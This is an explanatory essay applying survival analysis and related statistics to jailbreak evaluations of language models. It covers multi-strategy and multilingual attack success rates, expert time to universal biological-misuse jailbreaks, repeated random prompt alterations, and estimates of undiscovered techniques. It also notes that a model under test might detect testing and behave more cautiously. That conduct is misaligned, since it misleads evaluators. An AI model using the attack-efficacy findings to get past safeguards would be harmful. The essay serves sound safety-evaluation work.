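Gemini 3 Flash completed the most tasks when asked once, but Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook it by a wide margin when five strategies were tried. Someone ranking the models by single requests would therefore have been wrong about which was easiest to misuse with a few tries. Some of the increase must come from the extra tries, because one plain request was compared with the best of five or ten strategies. It is fairer to compare STING with X-Teaming, an automated method built for chatbots. With five strategies on Qwen3-Next, STING reached 67.8% and X-Teaming reached 27.0%.

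Talokar and colleagues summarise each discovery curve in one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD). It adds up the share of prompts broken after one strategy, after two, and so on:

RMJD(10) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

A prompt that breaks the model at the first strategy adds 1 to all ten terms, one that breaks it at the tenth adds 1 only to the last, and one that never breaks it adds nothing. RMJD averages this sum over prompts, so dividing it by ten gives the average success rate over budgets of one to ten strategies. Suppose two models each break on half of the prompts, one always at the first strategy and the other always at the tenth. They have the same attack success rate, but the first has an RMJD of 5 and the second 0.5. In the team's results, RMJD and task completion ranked the models in a similar order.

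RMJD measures effort in strategies, not hours or money, and one strategy can take from a few turns to ten. RMJD also depends on the attacker. When the team replaced the model that writes the plans with a weaker one, average task completion on Qwen3-Next fell from 69.7% to 58.8%. Weakening only the judges and the model that holds the conversation made little difference.

The results are also less precise than they would be if all the prompts were independent, because the four versions of each behaviour are likely to succeed or fail together. The team reports a margin of about 5 points for Qwen3-Next's success rate in English, which is what 176 independent prompts would produce. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, the variance would be 2.5 times as large and the margin would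 be about 8 points.

### Comparing languages within the same request

STING also attacked three of the models in six languages besides English. Comparing languages on all prompts at once would mix easy requests with hard ones, so Talokar and colleagues used a Cox model, which compares hazards, and stratified it by request. For request i at strategy s,

hᵢ(s | language) = baselineᵢ(s) × exp(β)

The baseline can vary by request and strategy number. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the same for all requests in a given language and equals 1 for English. A ratio of 2 means that at each strategy, an unbroken request is twice as likely to break in that language as in English.

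Fitting the model doesn't require estimating the baselines. Suppose that only the English and Telugu versions of a request are still unbroken, and that exactly one of them breaks at the next strategy. If the Telugu version's hazard is r times the English version's, the chance that the Telugu version broke is r/(1 + r), because the baseline multiplies both hazards and cancels. Fitting finds the ratios that best explain which versions broke first across all requests. Requests that never break in any language, or that break at the first strategy in all of them, provide no information about the effect of language.

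The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the hazard ratios, with those that exclude 1 in bold.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | **1.04–1.64** |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | **0.62–0.98** | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | **1.18–2.08** |
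| Telugu | **0.44–0.74** | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Earlier studies of chatbots found that jailbreaks were easier in languages with little training data. Here, five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, but two of those five suggest that jailbreaks were harder. If language made no difference, about one of the 18 intervals would still exclude 1 by chance. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only the intervals for Telugu on Qwen3-Next and, narrowly, Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash would still exclude 1.

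Even in the clearest result, the low hazard mostly reflects poor tool use, so it isn't evidence of better safeguards. When the team read the conversations, they found that Qwen3-Next often tried to do the harmful task in Hindi or Telugu but used the tools so badly that the output didn't meet the attacker's goal. A more capable version of the model could be easier to misuse in Telugu even if its refusals didn't change.

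Talokar and colleagues conclude that language has a limited effect on jailbreak success. That is fair for these models, but English may be somewhat safer. It had the lowest success rate of all seven languages on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.1, the rates ranged only from 44% to 53% and all of the intervals include 1, so more data might reveal a modest difference.

A hazard ratio also doesn't convert directly into a success rate. The interval for Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash is centred on a ratio of about 1.57. If all requests were equally hard, that ratio would raise the success rate from 60% in English to about 76% in Urdu, but the actual Urdu rate was 69%. This is probably partly because some requests succeed easily in every language and others fail in every language, so their outcomes don't change when the hazard rises by about half.

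An attacker who could switch languages broke more prompts. On Qwen3-Next, 99% of prompts were broken in at least one of the seven languages, compared with 89% in the best single language. The figures were 77% and 53% on GPT-5.1, and 82% and 69% on Gemini 3 Flash. But running seven languages also means up to 70 attempts per prompt instead of ten. The team reports no run of 70 attempts in English, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from switching languages.

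The similarly named *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measures how many rounds of pressure, up to eight, it takes before a model gives a wrong answer to a question it first answered correctly. A wrong answer after a misleading follow-up doesn't necessarily mean that a safeguard was bypassed, so these times aren't estimates of jailbreak effort. The results are still a reason to check the Cox model's assumptions, because the effects of some conversational features on the hazard changed from round to round, and the Cox model assumes that they stay constant.

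### The 40-fold rise in expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold figure compares two models. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, which came out six months later. The institute doesn't name the models or say whether they came from the same developer. It reports one time for each model, with no margin of error, and doesn't say how many searches each time is based on.

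We can roughly estimate the uncertainty by assuming that each time comes from a single search with a constant hazard. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. If the two models were equally hard to break, the chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + 42), or 2.3%. The 95% interval for the true ratio of average times runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. So the comparison is decent evidence that the second model was harder to break for this expert, but very weak evidence about how much harder. If search times vary less than a constant hazard implies, the interval is narrower.

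More searches would quickly make the estimated ratio more precise. If d searches succeed on each model, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(2/d). Estimating the ratio to within a factor of two in either direction, with 95% confidence, would take 16 successful searches on each model. When each search takes a working day, that is a lot of expert time, but it is feasible.

The ratio also depends partly on what had been published by the time of each test. On the first model, the expert applied a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. If nobody had published the first vulnerability, the first model might have looked several times more robust. The difference in success rates has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. The first attack succeeded on 98% of requests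 and the second on 89%, and reaching 98% on the second model would presumably have taken even longer.

The figure applies to an expert, and the gap between the two models could be larger for other people. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one on the second model. A novice might have been able to use the public vulnerability on the first. The institute also notes that its measure records whether the model complied, not whether the answers were accurate or usable by a beginner.

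The six-month gap also doesn't show that time caused the difference. In the same report, two recent models from different providers differed about tenfold in the expert time needed for a universal biological jailbreak, and the easier one took 30 minutes. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. Because models vary this much, comparing just two could show a large rise or a large fall in the time needed.

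The AI Security Institute presented the pair as an example of progress in certain systems. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the claim to certain models and categories of request and calls the progress "not universal". As the result spread, others described it more broadly. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", and Computer Weekly wrote of an increase from minutes to hours across multiple generations. Both descriptions are too broad, because a comparison of two models can't support a claim about generations.

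### What finding nothing is worth

All the searches the institute describes eventually succeeded. When a test finds nothing at all, there is no success time to average, but the result still limits how often successes can occur. For a search of E hours, as shown earlier, the limit is about 3/E per hour at 95% confidence. The same reasoning works for n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives

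p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, so called because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If none of the 520 prompts in the benchmark that Kaur examines produces a harmful answer, the upper limit is 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174 prompts. With 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%.

The limit assumes independent prompts, but benchmark prompts often come in families of near-paraphrases. Kaur's example has families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 between members. The variance is then 3.4 times as large, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%. The limit applies only to requests like those in the benchmark, however many prompts there are.

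An upper limit doesn't say how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. For that, Kaur again weighs a harm rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first, riskier hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the riskier one a probability of 44%. Even in an easier comparison than 0.1% against 0.05%, where the alternative is a model that never produces harm, the ratio would be 0.59, because a model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

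The same result, zero harmful answers among the 520, is strong evidence about more common harms. If the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, it shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one harmful answer would shift them that way by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five.

Kaur turns this around to find how many prompts a tester needs. To multiply the odds of the riskier hypothesis by τ or less, when its harm rate is p and the safer one's is rp, a clean test needs about

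n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

The table gives Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5, along with the number needed to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%.

| What a clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate is p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
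| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, needs the last row. Existing benchmarks are big enough for that at a harm rate of 1%, but far too small at 0.01%. If a test is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe for harm rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur says nobody has shown that weapons-related harms are more common than that, but doesn't claim that they are that rare. For harms in that range, Kaur recommends finding other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

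Comparing two models is even harder. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 per model, the chance is 23%.

A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the attack procedure succeeds on an unsafe model than on a safe one. Suppose an expert campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would break the safe model 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns would divide the odds by less than eight. If it would break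 both equally often, its failure provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, even if its attack success rate is high.

For a campaign measured in hours, the likelihood ratio is the ratio of two survival functions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this team takes an average of 10 hours to break a weakly defended model and 400 hours to break a strongly defended one, and that the hazard is constant for each. After two hours without success, the ratio is e^(−0.2)/e^(−0.005), or 0.82, so the team has learned little. After 20 hours it is 0.14, and the odds that the model is weakly defended have fallen by a factor of seven.

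Counting each prompt as an independent trial exaggerates this evidence. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one campaign. To replicate it, a different person has to start again without the first expert's notes.

The calculation also needs the two success rates, which testers rarely know. They can estimate the first with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the result of this test. Without that result, the thousands of hours that testers spent on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak are hard to interpret, because we don't know how often the same people would have broken a weaker model in the same time. A control can mislead if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously than usual.

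The success rate on safe models is harder to measure, because a tester would need a model known to be safe enough. The UK institute may not have one, since it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. As a fallback, Kaur puts an upper limit on the success rate, which gives a lower limit on how much evidence of safety a failed search provides.

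## Where the assumptions of survival analysis fail

In the ten-search example, somebody logged every search, including the failures, and the one person who stopped early did so, as far as we know, for a reason unrelated to the search. Public evidence about jailbreaks rarely meets either condition. Lists of jailbreaks include only those already known, developers fix some flaws before outsiders see a model, and testers give up when a search is going badly. Statisticians have remedies for these problems, many developed while studying AIDS and cancer, but each remedy replaces the failed assumption with a new one.

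### Why newer models seem to fall faster

Imagine that for every model, the time from release until someone publicly reports a given jailbreak follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months. Anyone who compiles a list today can include only jailbreaks whose reporting time is shorter than the model's age, t*. The average reporting time on the list is then

E[T | T ≤ t*] = 12 − t* / (exp(t*/12) − 1)

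which is about 2.8 months for a model released 6 months ago and 8.2 months for one released 24 months ago. The newer model seems to fall three times as fast, although the two differ only in age. Statisticians call this right truncation, because a case enters the data only if its event happens before a cut-off. It is harder to deal with than censoring. A failed search at least leaves an entry in a log, but a jailbreak that nobody has reported yet leaves nothing.

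Truncation can also hide real differences between models. If two models had true means of 6 and 24 months, lists compiled six months after release would show averages of 2.5 and 2.9 months.

Drug safety has a very similar problem. Doctors report suspected side effects to a database, which therefore has no entries for patients whose reaction is still to come. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, correct for this by changing what each case contributes to the likelihood, the function that an analyst maximises to fit a model. Let F(t) be the probability that the event happens by time t, and f(t) its density. A case observed at time t normally contributes f(t), but a truncated one should contribute

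f(t) / F(t*)

because it could enter the data only if its time was at most t*.

In the study's simulations, ignoring truncation caused large errors that more data barely reduced. When the true rate was 0.05 and the observation window covered at most half of all reaction times, the uncorrected estimate from 100 cases averaged nearly five times the true rate (too high by 0.195). With 500 cases it was still too high by 0.193. The corrected estimate was off by 0.008 with 100 cases and by less than 0.001 with 500. But when the window covered only a quarter of reaction times, the fitting procedure failed on 224 of 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 cases. The study also analysed 64 French cases of lymphoma after treatment with a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, and the correction changed the estimated mean time to onset by at least 58 weeks.

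The corrected likelihood still leaves something undetermined. Suppose we multiply F by a constant c at every time up to t*. The density f is multiplied by c as well, so

cf(t) / cF(t*) = f(t) / F(t*)

and the likelihood stays the same. F(t*) is the share of all jailbreaks that people report within the window. The data therefore fit equally well whether that share is 100% or, in an example from Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, 0.1%.

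An analyst who assumes an exponential distribution does get an answer, because under that assumption the curve before t* determines the curve after it. In the 12-month example, people have reported 39% of the jailbreaks after six months. But if reports followed the same declining pace for six months and then stopped for good, the data up to that point would be identical. A good fit inside the window is therefore no evidence about what happens afterwards. Seaman and colleagues warn in particular about populations where some members take much longer than the rest, such as Covid patients kept alive for a long time on ventilators. Jailbreaks covered by non-disclosure agreements could well be such a group.

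A more cautious approach is to repeat the analysis for a range of assumed shares. The *coxrt vignette*, which documents a software package for right-truncated data, does this for people who caught HIV from blood transfusions, comparing those aged 59 or under with those who were older. The longest observable time from infection to AIDS was 3.5 years. The estimated hazard ratio is 3.2 if nobody takes longer than that, and 7.7 if 55% of the older group does. An analyst comparing two models' jailbreaks could vary the unreported share in the same way.

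### Correcting counts for reporting delay

If reports include each jailbreak's discovery date, an analyst can estimate the usual reporting delay from older finds and scale up the recent counts to account for jailbreaks not yet reported. Epidemiologists developed such methods for AIDS because cases took months to reach the central registries.

| Found in | Public in the same month | Public one month later | Public two months later | Public so far | Estimated total |
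|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| February | 30 | 15 | not yet known | 45 | 60 |
| March | 40 | not yet known | not yet known | 40 | 80 |

The calculation starts with the longest delay. Three quarters of January's finds (30 of 40) became public within one month. Of the 75 finds from January and February that became public within one month, two thirds (50) did so in the month of discovery. Multiplying the two shares gives one half, the estimated share of all finds that become public in the month of discovery. March's 40 public finds therefore represent about 80 in total, and February's 45 represent 45/0.75, or 60. By this estimate, the number of finds has doubled since January, although the public counts look flat.

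Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, worked out the general version, which amounts to running the Kaplan–Meier estimator backwards in time. It recovers only what they call the "identifiable aspects" of the distribution. In the example, it recovers the distribution only for delays of up to two months, so the estimated totals also omit finds that take longer to become public.

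Averaging only the delays on the list makes delays look too short. The 125 public finds had an average delay of 0.36 months, but the corrected average is 0.75 months. According to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, this error is largest while an epidemic is growing, because many cases are then recent and those with long delays have yet to appear. The same is probably true in the weeks after a popular model's launch, when many people start attacking it at once.

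Small monthly counts make the estimated shares unreliable, so analysts sometimes assume a smooth distribution of delays instead. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) fitted such a distribution with a correction for truncation and used it to estimate recent case numbers.

All these corrections need predictable delays, but AIDS reporting delays varied a good deal. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (Brookmeyer and Liao, 1990) found that in the United States they were shortest in the Northeast and longest in the South, and that they tended to lengthen over time. If a new bounty with a non-disclosure agreement had cut the share of March finds published at once from 50% to 25%, the 40 public finds would represent 160, twice the estimate. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) lets delays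 depend on recorded facts, which for jailbreaks could include the type of finder. That helps with stable differences between groups, but it can't reveal a change in March, because at the end of March nobody has yet seen any of that month's longer delays.

Few public jailbreak reports include a discovery date. Mindgard's emails to Moonshot give an approximate date, which puts the delay between discovery and publication at about two months, but a finding that is never published has no such delay to measure.

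### Flaws that developers fixed before release

The public record also omits flaws that developers found and fixed before release. This is left truncation, in which a time can enter the data only if it exceeds some minimum. *Nonidentifiability in the presence of factorization for truncated data* (2019) notes that long times are then often over-represented. The transfusion data were also left-truncated. *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) explains that cases before 1982 are missing because HIV was unknown, so nobody would have classified them properly.

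Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers find each flaw at a constant hazard, taking 10 weeks on average. The developer tests for 5 weeks and fixes everything it finds, which removes 39% of the flaws. If outsiders then search at the same rate, they find the remaining flaws an average of 15 weeks after testing began. Using 15 weeks as the mean time to find a flaw would overestimate it by half.

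Whether omitting flaws fixed before release is an error depends on what is being estimated. These flaws don't affect the released model's robustness, because they no longer exist. They do matter for estimating how hard it is to find flaws in an untested model, for example to predict what would happen if a developer skipped its pre-release tests.

The Lynden-Bell estimator corrects this. It is the Kaplan–Meier calculation, except that a flaw counts as at risk only from the moment it could have entered the record. In the example, each surviving flaw contributes only the time after week 5, which averages 10 weeks, so the estimate is correct. *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025) gives formal conditions for the version that also allows for censoring. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the entry time must be independent of the event time, and there must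 be a reasonable chance of observing a case.

Independence fails if a developer postpones a release because its testers keep finding flaws, since the entry time then depends on how quickly they find them. If every model gets at least five weeks of testing before release, the public record contains no information about those weeks, and only the developer's logs could supply it.

### Searches that stop for a reason

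Testers often give up because they are getting nowhere. In a hypothetical study, 100 people each plan to spend ten hours searching for a jailbreak. After five hours nobody has succeeded, and their logs show that 50 are making progress and 50 have stalled. All 50 who are making progress continue, and 40 of them succeed. Of the 50 who have stalled, 40 give up, and two of the remaining ten succeed.

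Kaplan–Meier uses the 60 people who continued. Since 42 of them succeeded, it estimates that the model survives ten hours of searching 30% of the time. But if the 40 who gave up would have done only as well as the stalled searchers who continued, they would have added eight successes, for a total of 50 and a survival rate of 50%. In that case, Kaplan–Meier underestimates the model's robustness because it assumes that the people who gave up would have succeeded as often as everyone who continued.

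A patch can cause the opposite error. If a developer notices that an attack is close to succeeding and blocks it, the searches cut short are the ones that were most likely to succeed. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is harder to classify. It followed a report of a narrow jailbreak and cut short public searches for a universal one. If the narrow jailbreak was a step towards a universal one, the suspension interrupted searches that were unusually likely to succeed. Otherwise, the interruption was unrelated to their chances of success.

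Inverse probability of censoring weights can correct the estimate in the invented study. Each person who continued counts as one divided by the chance that somebody in the same recorded state would continue. That chance was 1 for people making progress and 10/50 for stalled ones, so their weights are 1 and 5:

weighted successes = 40 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 50 out of 100

This requires the logs to capture everything that affects both stopping and success. If the ten stalled people who stayed had a promising idea they never wrote down, they would poorly represent those who quit. *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022) raises the same doubt about medical data, where recorded facts rarely capture all the differences in patients' prospects. Searchers in every state must also have some chance of continuing, because if all 50 stalled searchers had given up, there would be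 nobody to weight. The analyst must also estimate those chances correctly. Even then the result is imprecise, since one more success among the ten would lower the survival estimate by five points.

Logs alone are not enough to test whether stopping depends on the time to success. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved this for animals exposed to several causes of death, and the same argument applies to searches. Let T be the time at which a search would succeed and C the time at which the searcher would otherwise stop. A log records only the earlier of the two and which one it was. Tsiatis showed that whatever the true relation between T and C, some pair of independent times would produce exactly the same logs. The hazards of these two independent times are the rates at which searches still running at each moment succeed and stop, respectively.

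His example has two causes of death, but it describes searchers who give up quite well. Put in terms of hours of searching, it is

P(T > t and C > c) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc)

The last term makes T and C negatively related, so people tend to abandon soonest the searches that would take longest. Setting c to zero gives the true survival function, exp(−0.1t), which is 37% at ten hours. Among searches still running at time t, however, the success rate is 0.1 + 0.02t. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is based on the sum of those rates over time, so even with unlimited searches it would be exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), which is 14% at ten hours.

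Tsiatis also criticised researchers who assumed independence and then took comfort in how well their model fit the data. A good fit doesn't confirm independence, because there is always an independent model that fits. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) points out that this also makes a statistical test for independence impossible, since the test would have to distinguish data sets that look the same.

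The result may not apply under stronger assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which recorded facts about each case are enough to recover the separate distributions, if those facts affect the times in one of two specified ways. The logs aren't enough to determine whether jailbreak searches meet such conditions.

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything can report worst-case bounds, like the 40% and 50% for the ten searches with one early dropout. The lower bound counts everyone who stopped as a success, and the upper bound counts them all as failures:

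share still searching at t ≤ S(t) ≤ 1 − share that succeeded by t

In the study of 100 people, 18 were still unsuccessful at the end and 42 had succeeded, so the bounds are 18% and 58%. The gap between them always equals the share of people who stopped early, which here is 40%. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, trace these bounds to Peterson and call them pointwise sharp, meaning that at any single time they can't be narrowed without further assumptions. Paying testers for a fixed number of hours would help keep the gap small, because few of them would stop early.

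Another option for withdrawals is to estimate the chance that somebody breaks the model while it is still available. This doesn't require independence, because it concerns events that actually happen, not what would have happened if the model had stayed online. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) recommends the equivalent for cancer patients who may die of something else before a relapse. A company choosing a model may well want this figure. But it would make a weak model look good if its developer withdrew it quickly, so it is a poor measure of the safeguards themselves.

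### Requests of unequal difficulty

Even with complete logs and no early stopping, an average success rate can mislead, as in the example of the two invented models with the same 10% rate. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of success on half the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. If we applied the 5.05% average to every request, we would predict that 99% would be broken after 100 tries. The correct figure is about 55%, because nearly all the easy requests would be broken but only 9.5% of the hard ones.

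No single request becomes harder, but the hazard for the whole set falls from 5.05% on the first try to 2.7% after ten and 0.15% after 50 as the easy requests drop out. This could explain why half the successes of the automated attack on Fable 5 came at the first step, even if the model's caution and the attacker's ideas stayed the same.

The remedy is a frailty model, which gives each request its own success rate and estimates how those rates are distributed. *Escaping Alignment* does this for attacks that send many random alterations of the same prompt. It borrows its mathematics from physical models of particles escaping from traps. Prompt b has a fixed barrier α, each alteration a adds a random barrier η drawn from an exponential distribution, and the chance that one response is harmful is

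p = exp(−α − η/T)

capped at 1, where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. When we average over alterations, each prompt has a constant success rate per try. Across prompts the logarithms of these rates roughly follow a bell curve, so a few prompts are extremely hard.

Earlier work had described the share of prompts still unbroken after N tries as a power law, proportional to N^(−ν) with a fixed exponent ν. Biroli, the physicist who developed the trap model, found that the exponent keeps rising. On a small Qwen model, it rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Doubling the number of tries reduces the unbroken share by 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. Any short stretch of the curve looks like a power law, but extrapolating from it gives wrong predictions. The trap model, fitted to at most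 100 alterations per prompt, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 alterations to within a factor of about 1.2. Power laws missed by factors of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster exponential fall. Biroli argues that this comes from the test set rather than the model under attack. With 400 prompts, one especially hard prompt eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining survival. Since that prompt has a constant success rate, the curve from then on is an ordinary exponential. When he used random subsets of the prompts, the exponential fall began earlier in smaller subsets, as this explanation predicts. When the hardest prompt begins to dominate also depends on the judge. This happened at roughly 100 tries with a lenient judge, while the fitted model gives a figure of about 20,000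 for a stricter one.

Prompts that never produce a jailbreak have to stay in the analysis as censored observations. For Llama-3.1-8B, fitting each prompt separately meant discarding 20 of 100 prompts, mostly because they had too few successes. This raised the typical success rate, calculated from the statistical model's formula, from about 6% per try to 13%.

The tests covered open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on one set of English prompts. The theory requires random, independent alterations, so it doesn't describe attackers who learn from each response. Its forecasts depend on the assumed distribution fitting the hardest prompts, which have the least data.

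### Requests that may never break

The trap model assumes that every prompt breaks eventually. A filter that blocks certain answers however the user asks might make some requests truly unbreakable. Medical statisticians have modelled such a group since around 1950, to describe cancer patients whose disease never returns. If π is the share that never breaks and Sᵤ is the survival function of the rest, then

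S(t) = π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t)

Cure models assume that a fraction π of requests never break, so the survival curve falls and then levels off at π. But a curve can also appear to level off because the remaining requests break very slowly. Suppose the requests with a 0.1% success rate in the last example never broke at all. After 20 tries at each of the 100 requests, we would expect 44 successes instead of 45, a difference far too small to notice. After 3,000 tries at each, we would expect 50 instead of 97 or 98. But if the hard requests had a success rate of one in a million, even 3,000 tries at each would probably not distinguish them from requests that never break.

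Putter and Andersen show that formal tests don't solve this. They simulated 5,000 people in two groups with the same hazard, which rose and fell in waves and came close to zero at regular intervals. Everyone would eventually have had the event. When observation ended during the first quiet period, the standard tests indicated a real plateau and sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated that 56% of one group and 54% of the other were immune. When observation continued to the next quiet period, the tests gave the same result, but the estimate fell to about 25%. They admit that the curve looks contrived for a disease. It is less contrived for jailbreaks, where a burst of successes may follow when a new technique is published, and a quiet period may then last until the next one.

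Plateaus can also appear when another event prevents the one being measured. In a cure model fitted to data on 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, patients over 30 appeared somewhat more likely to be cured of relapse. The explanation from the competing-risks analysis was that older patients more often died before they could relapse. Similarly, a model that its developer withdraws after a month may have no known universal jailbreak because people had too little time to find one.

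Estimating π requires every event that will ever occur to do so before observation ends, and Putter and Andersen therefore advise against cure models for most medical uses. The case for using them on jailbreaks seems no better, since a request with a small, constant chance of success on each try may first succeed after observation ends, however long it lasts. The exception is when there is an independent reason, such as the design of a filter, to think that some requests can't succeed.

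The apparent size of the never-broken group also depends on the judge. *Escaping Alignment* tested the small Qwen model on 10,000 alterations of each of 400 prompts. Every prompt broke at least 90 times under the lenient judge, but five never broke under the stricter judge, and 39 never broke when both judges had to agree. In a human audit, only 14% of the lenient judge's successes were harmful, so some prompts may count as broken only because of false positives. But the 39 unbroken prompts might still break with more tries. A prompt with a success rate of 0.003% per try has a 74% chance of surviving 10,000 tries but only a 5% chance of surviving 100,000.

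## Estimating how many kinds of jailbreak remain unseen

Survival analysis estimates how long it will take someone to jailbreak a model, but a developer may also want to know how many working techniques nobody has found yet. Ecologists estimate how many species they missed in a forest survey by looking at how often they saw the same species more than once. Similarly, if nearly every jailbreak report describes a technique that testers have seen many times, few common techniques are probably left to find, but if most reports describe something new, there are probably many more.

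### Two teams with overlapping finds

To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist can catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. This is capture–recapture, and it works for red teams too. In an invented example, two teams attack the same model separately. Team A finds 30 techniques and team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team A therefore found half of team B's techniques. If team B's finds are a fair sample of everything that works, team A also found half of everything that works, so

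estimated total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 techniques, which leaves an estimated 18 unseen. The estimate is rough because the teams found so few techniques. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from 42, which would mean the teams found everything, to about 75.

The estimate is too low if both teams use the same playbook. Suppose 100 techniques work. Independent teams that found 30 and 24 of them would have about 7 in common (30 × 24 / 100 = 7.2), and the formula would give a total close to 100. But suppose both teams search only the 60 techniques covered by a shared playbook. If A finds half of those and B independently finds 40%, they will have 30 and 24 finds, with 12 in common. The formula then gives 60, the size of the playbook, because the 40 techniques outside it don't affect the data.

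Even without a playbook, both teams will tend to find the easy techniques. In general, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the chances that A and B find technique i, and let ā and b̄ be their averages over all N techniques. If the teams don't share notes,

expected overlap = N × (ā × b̄ + Cov(a, b))

In the playbook example, ā × b̄ is 0.072, and the covariance of 0.048 raises the expected overlap from 7 to 12. A negative covariance makes the estimate too high, as happens when one team concentrates on text attacks and the other on images.

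A third team, C, would let an analyst estimate how strongly the finds of each pair of teams are related. But the analyst would have to assume that A's and B's finds are related in the same way among the techniques C found as among those C missed. A playbook shared by all three teams would violate that assumption.

### How likely the next report is to be new

A single stream of reports can be enough if it includes repeats. Suppose a developer receives 200 reports of working jailbreaks that use 42 techniques between them. Eighteen techniques appear in one report each (singletons), nine appear in two, and the other 15 account for the remaining 164 reports. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes and I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the singletons by the number of reports:

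estimated missing mass = 18 / 200 = 9%

To see why, take away one report and check whether its technique appears in the other 199. For 18 of the 200 reports it doesn't, so each of those would have looked new if it had arrived last. If the reports are independent draws from the same source, their order is arbitrary, and 9% estimates the chance that the last report was new. The chance for the next one is slightly lower. If technique i has probability pᵢ of appearing in any given report, then after n reports

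average estimate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

average missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, according to a proof cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). For 200 reports, that is at most half a percentage point.

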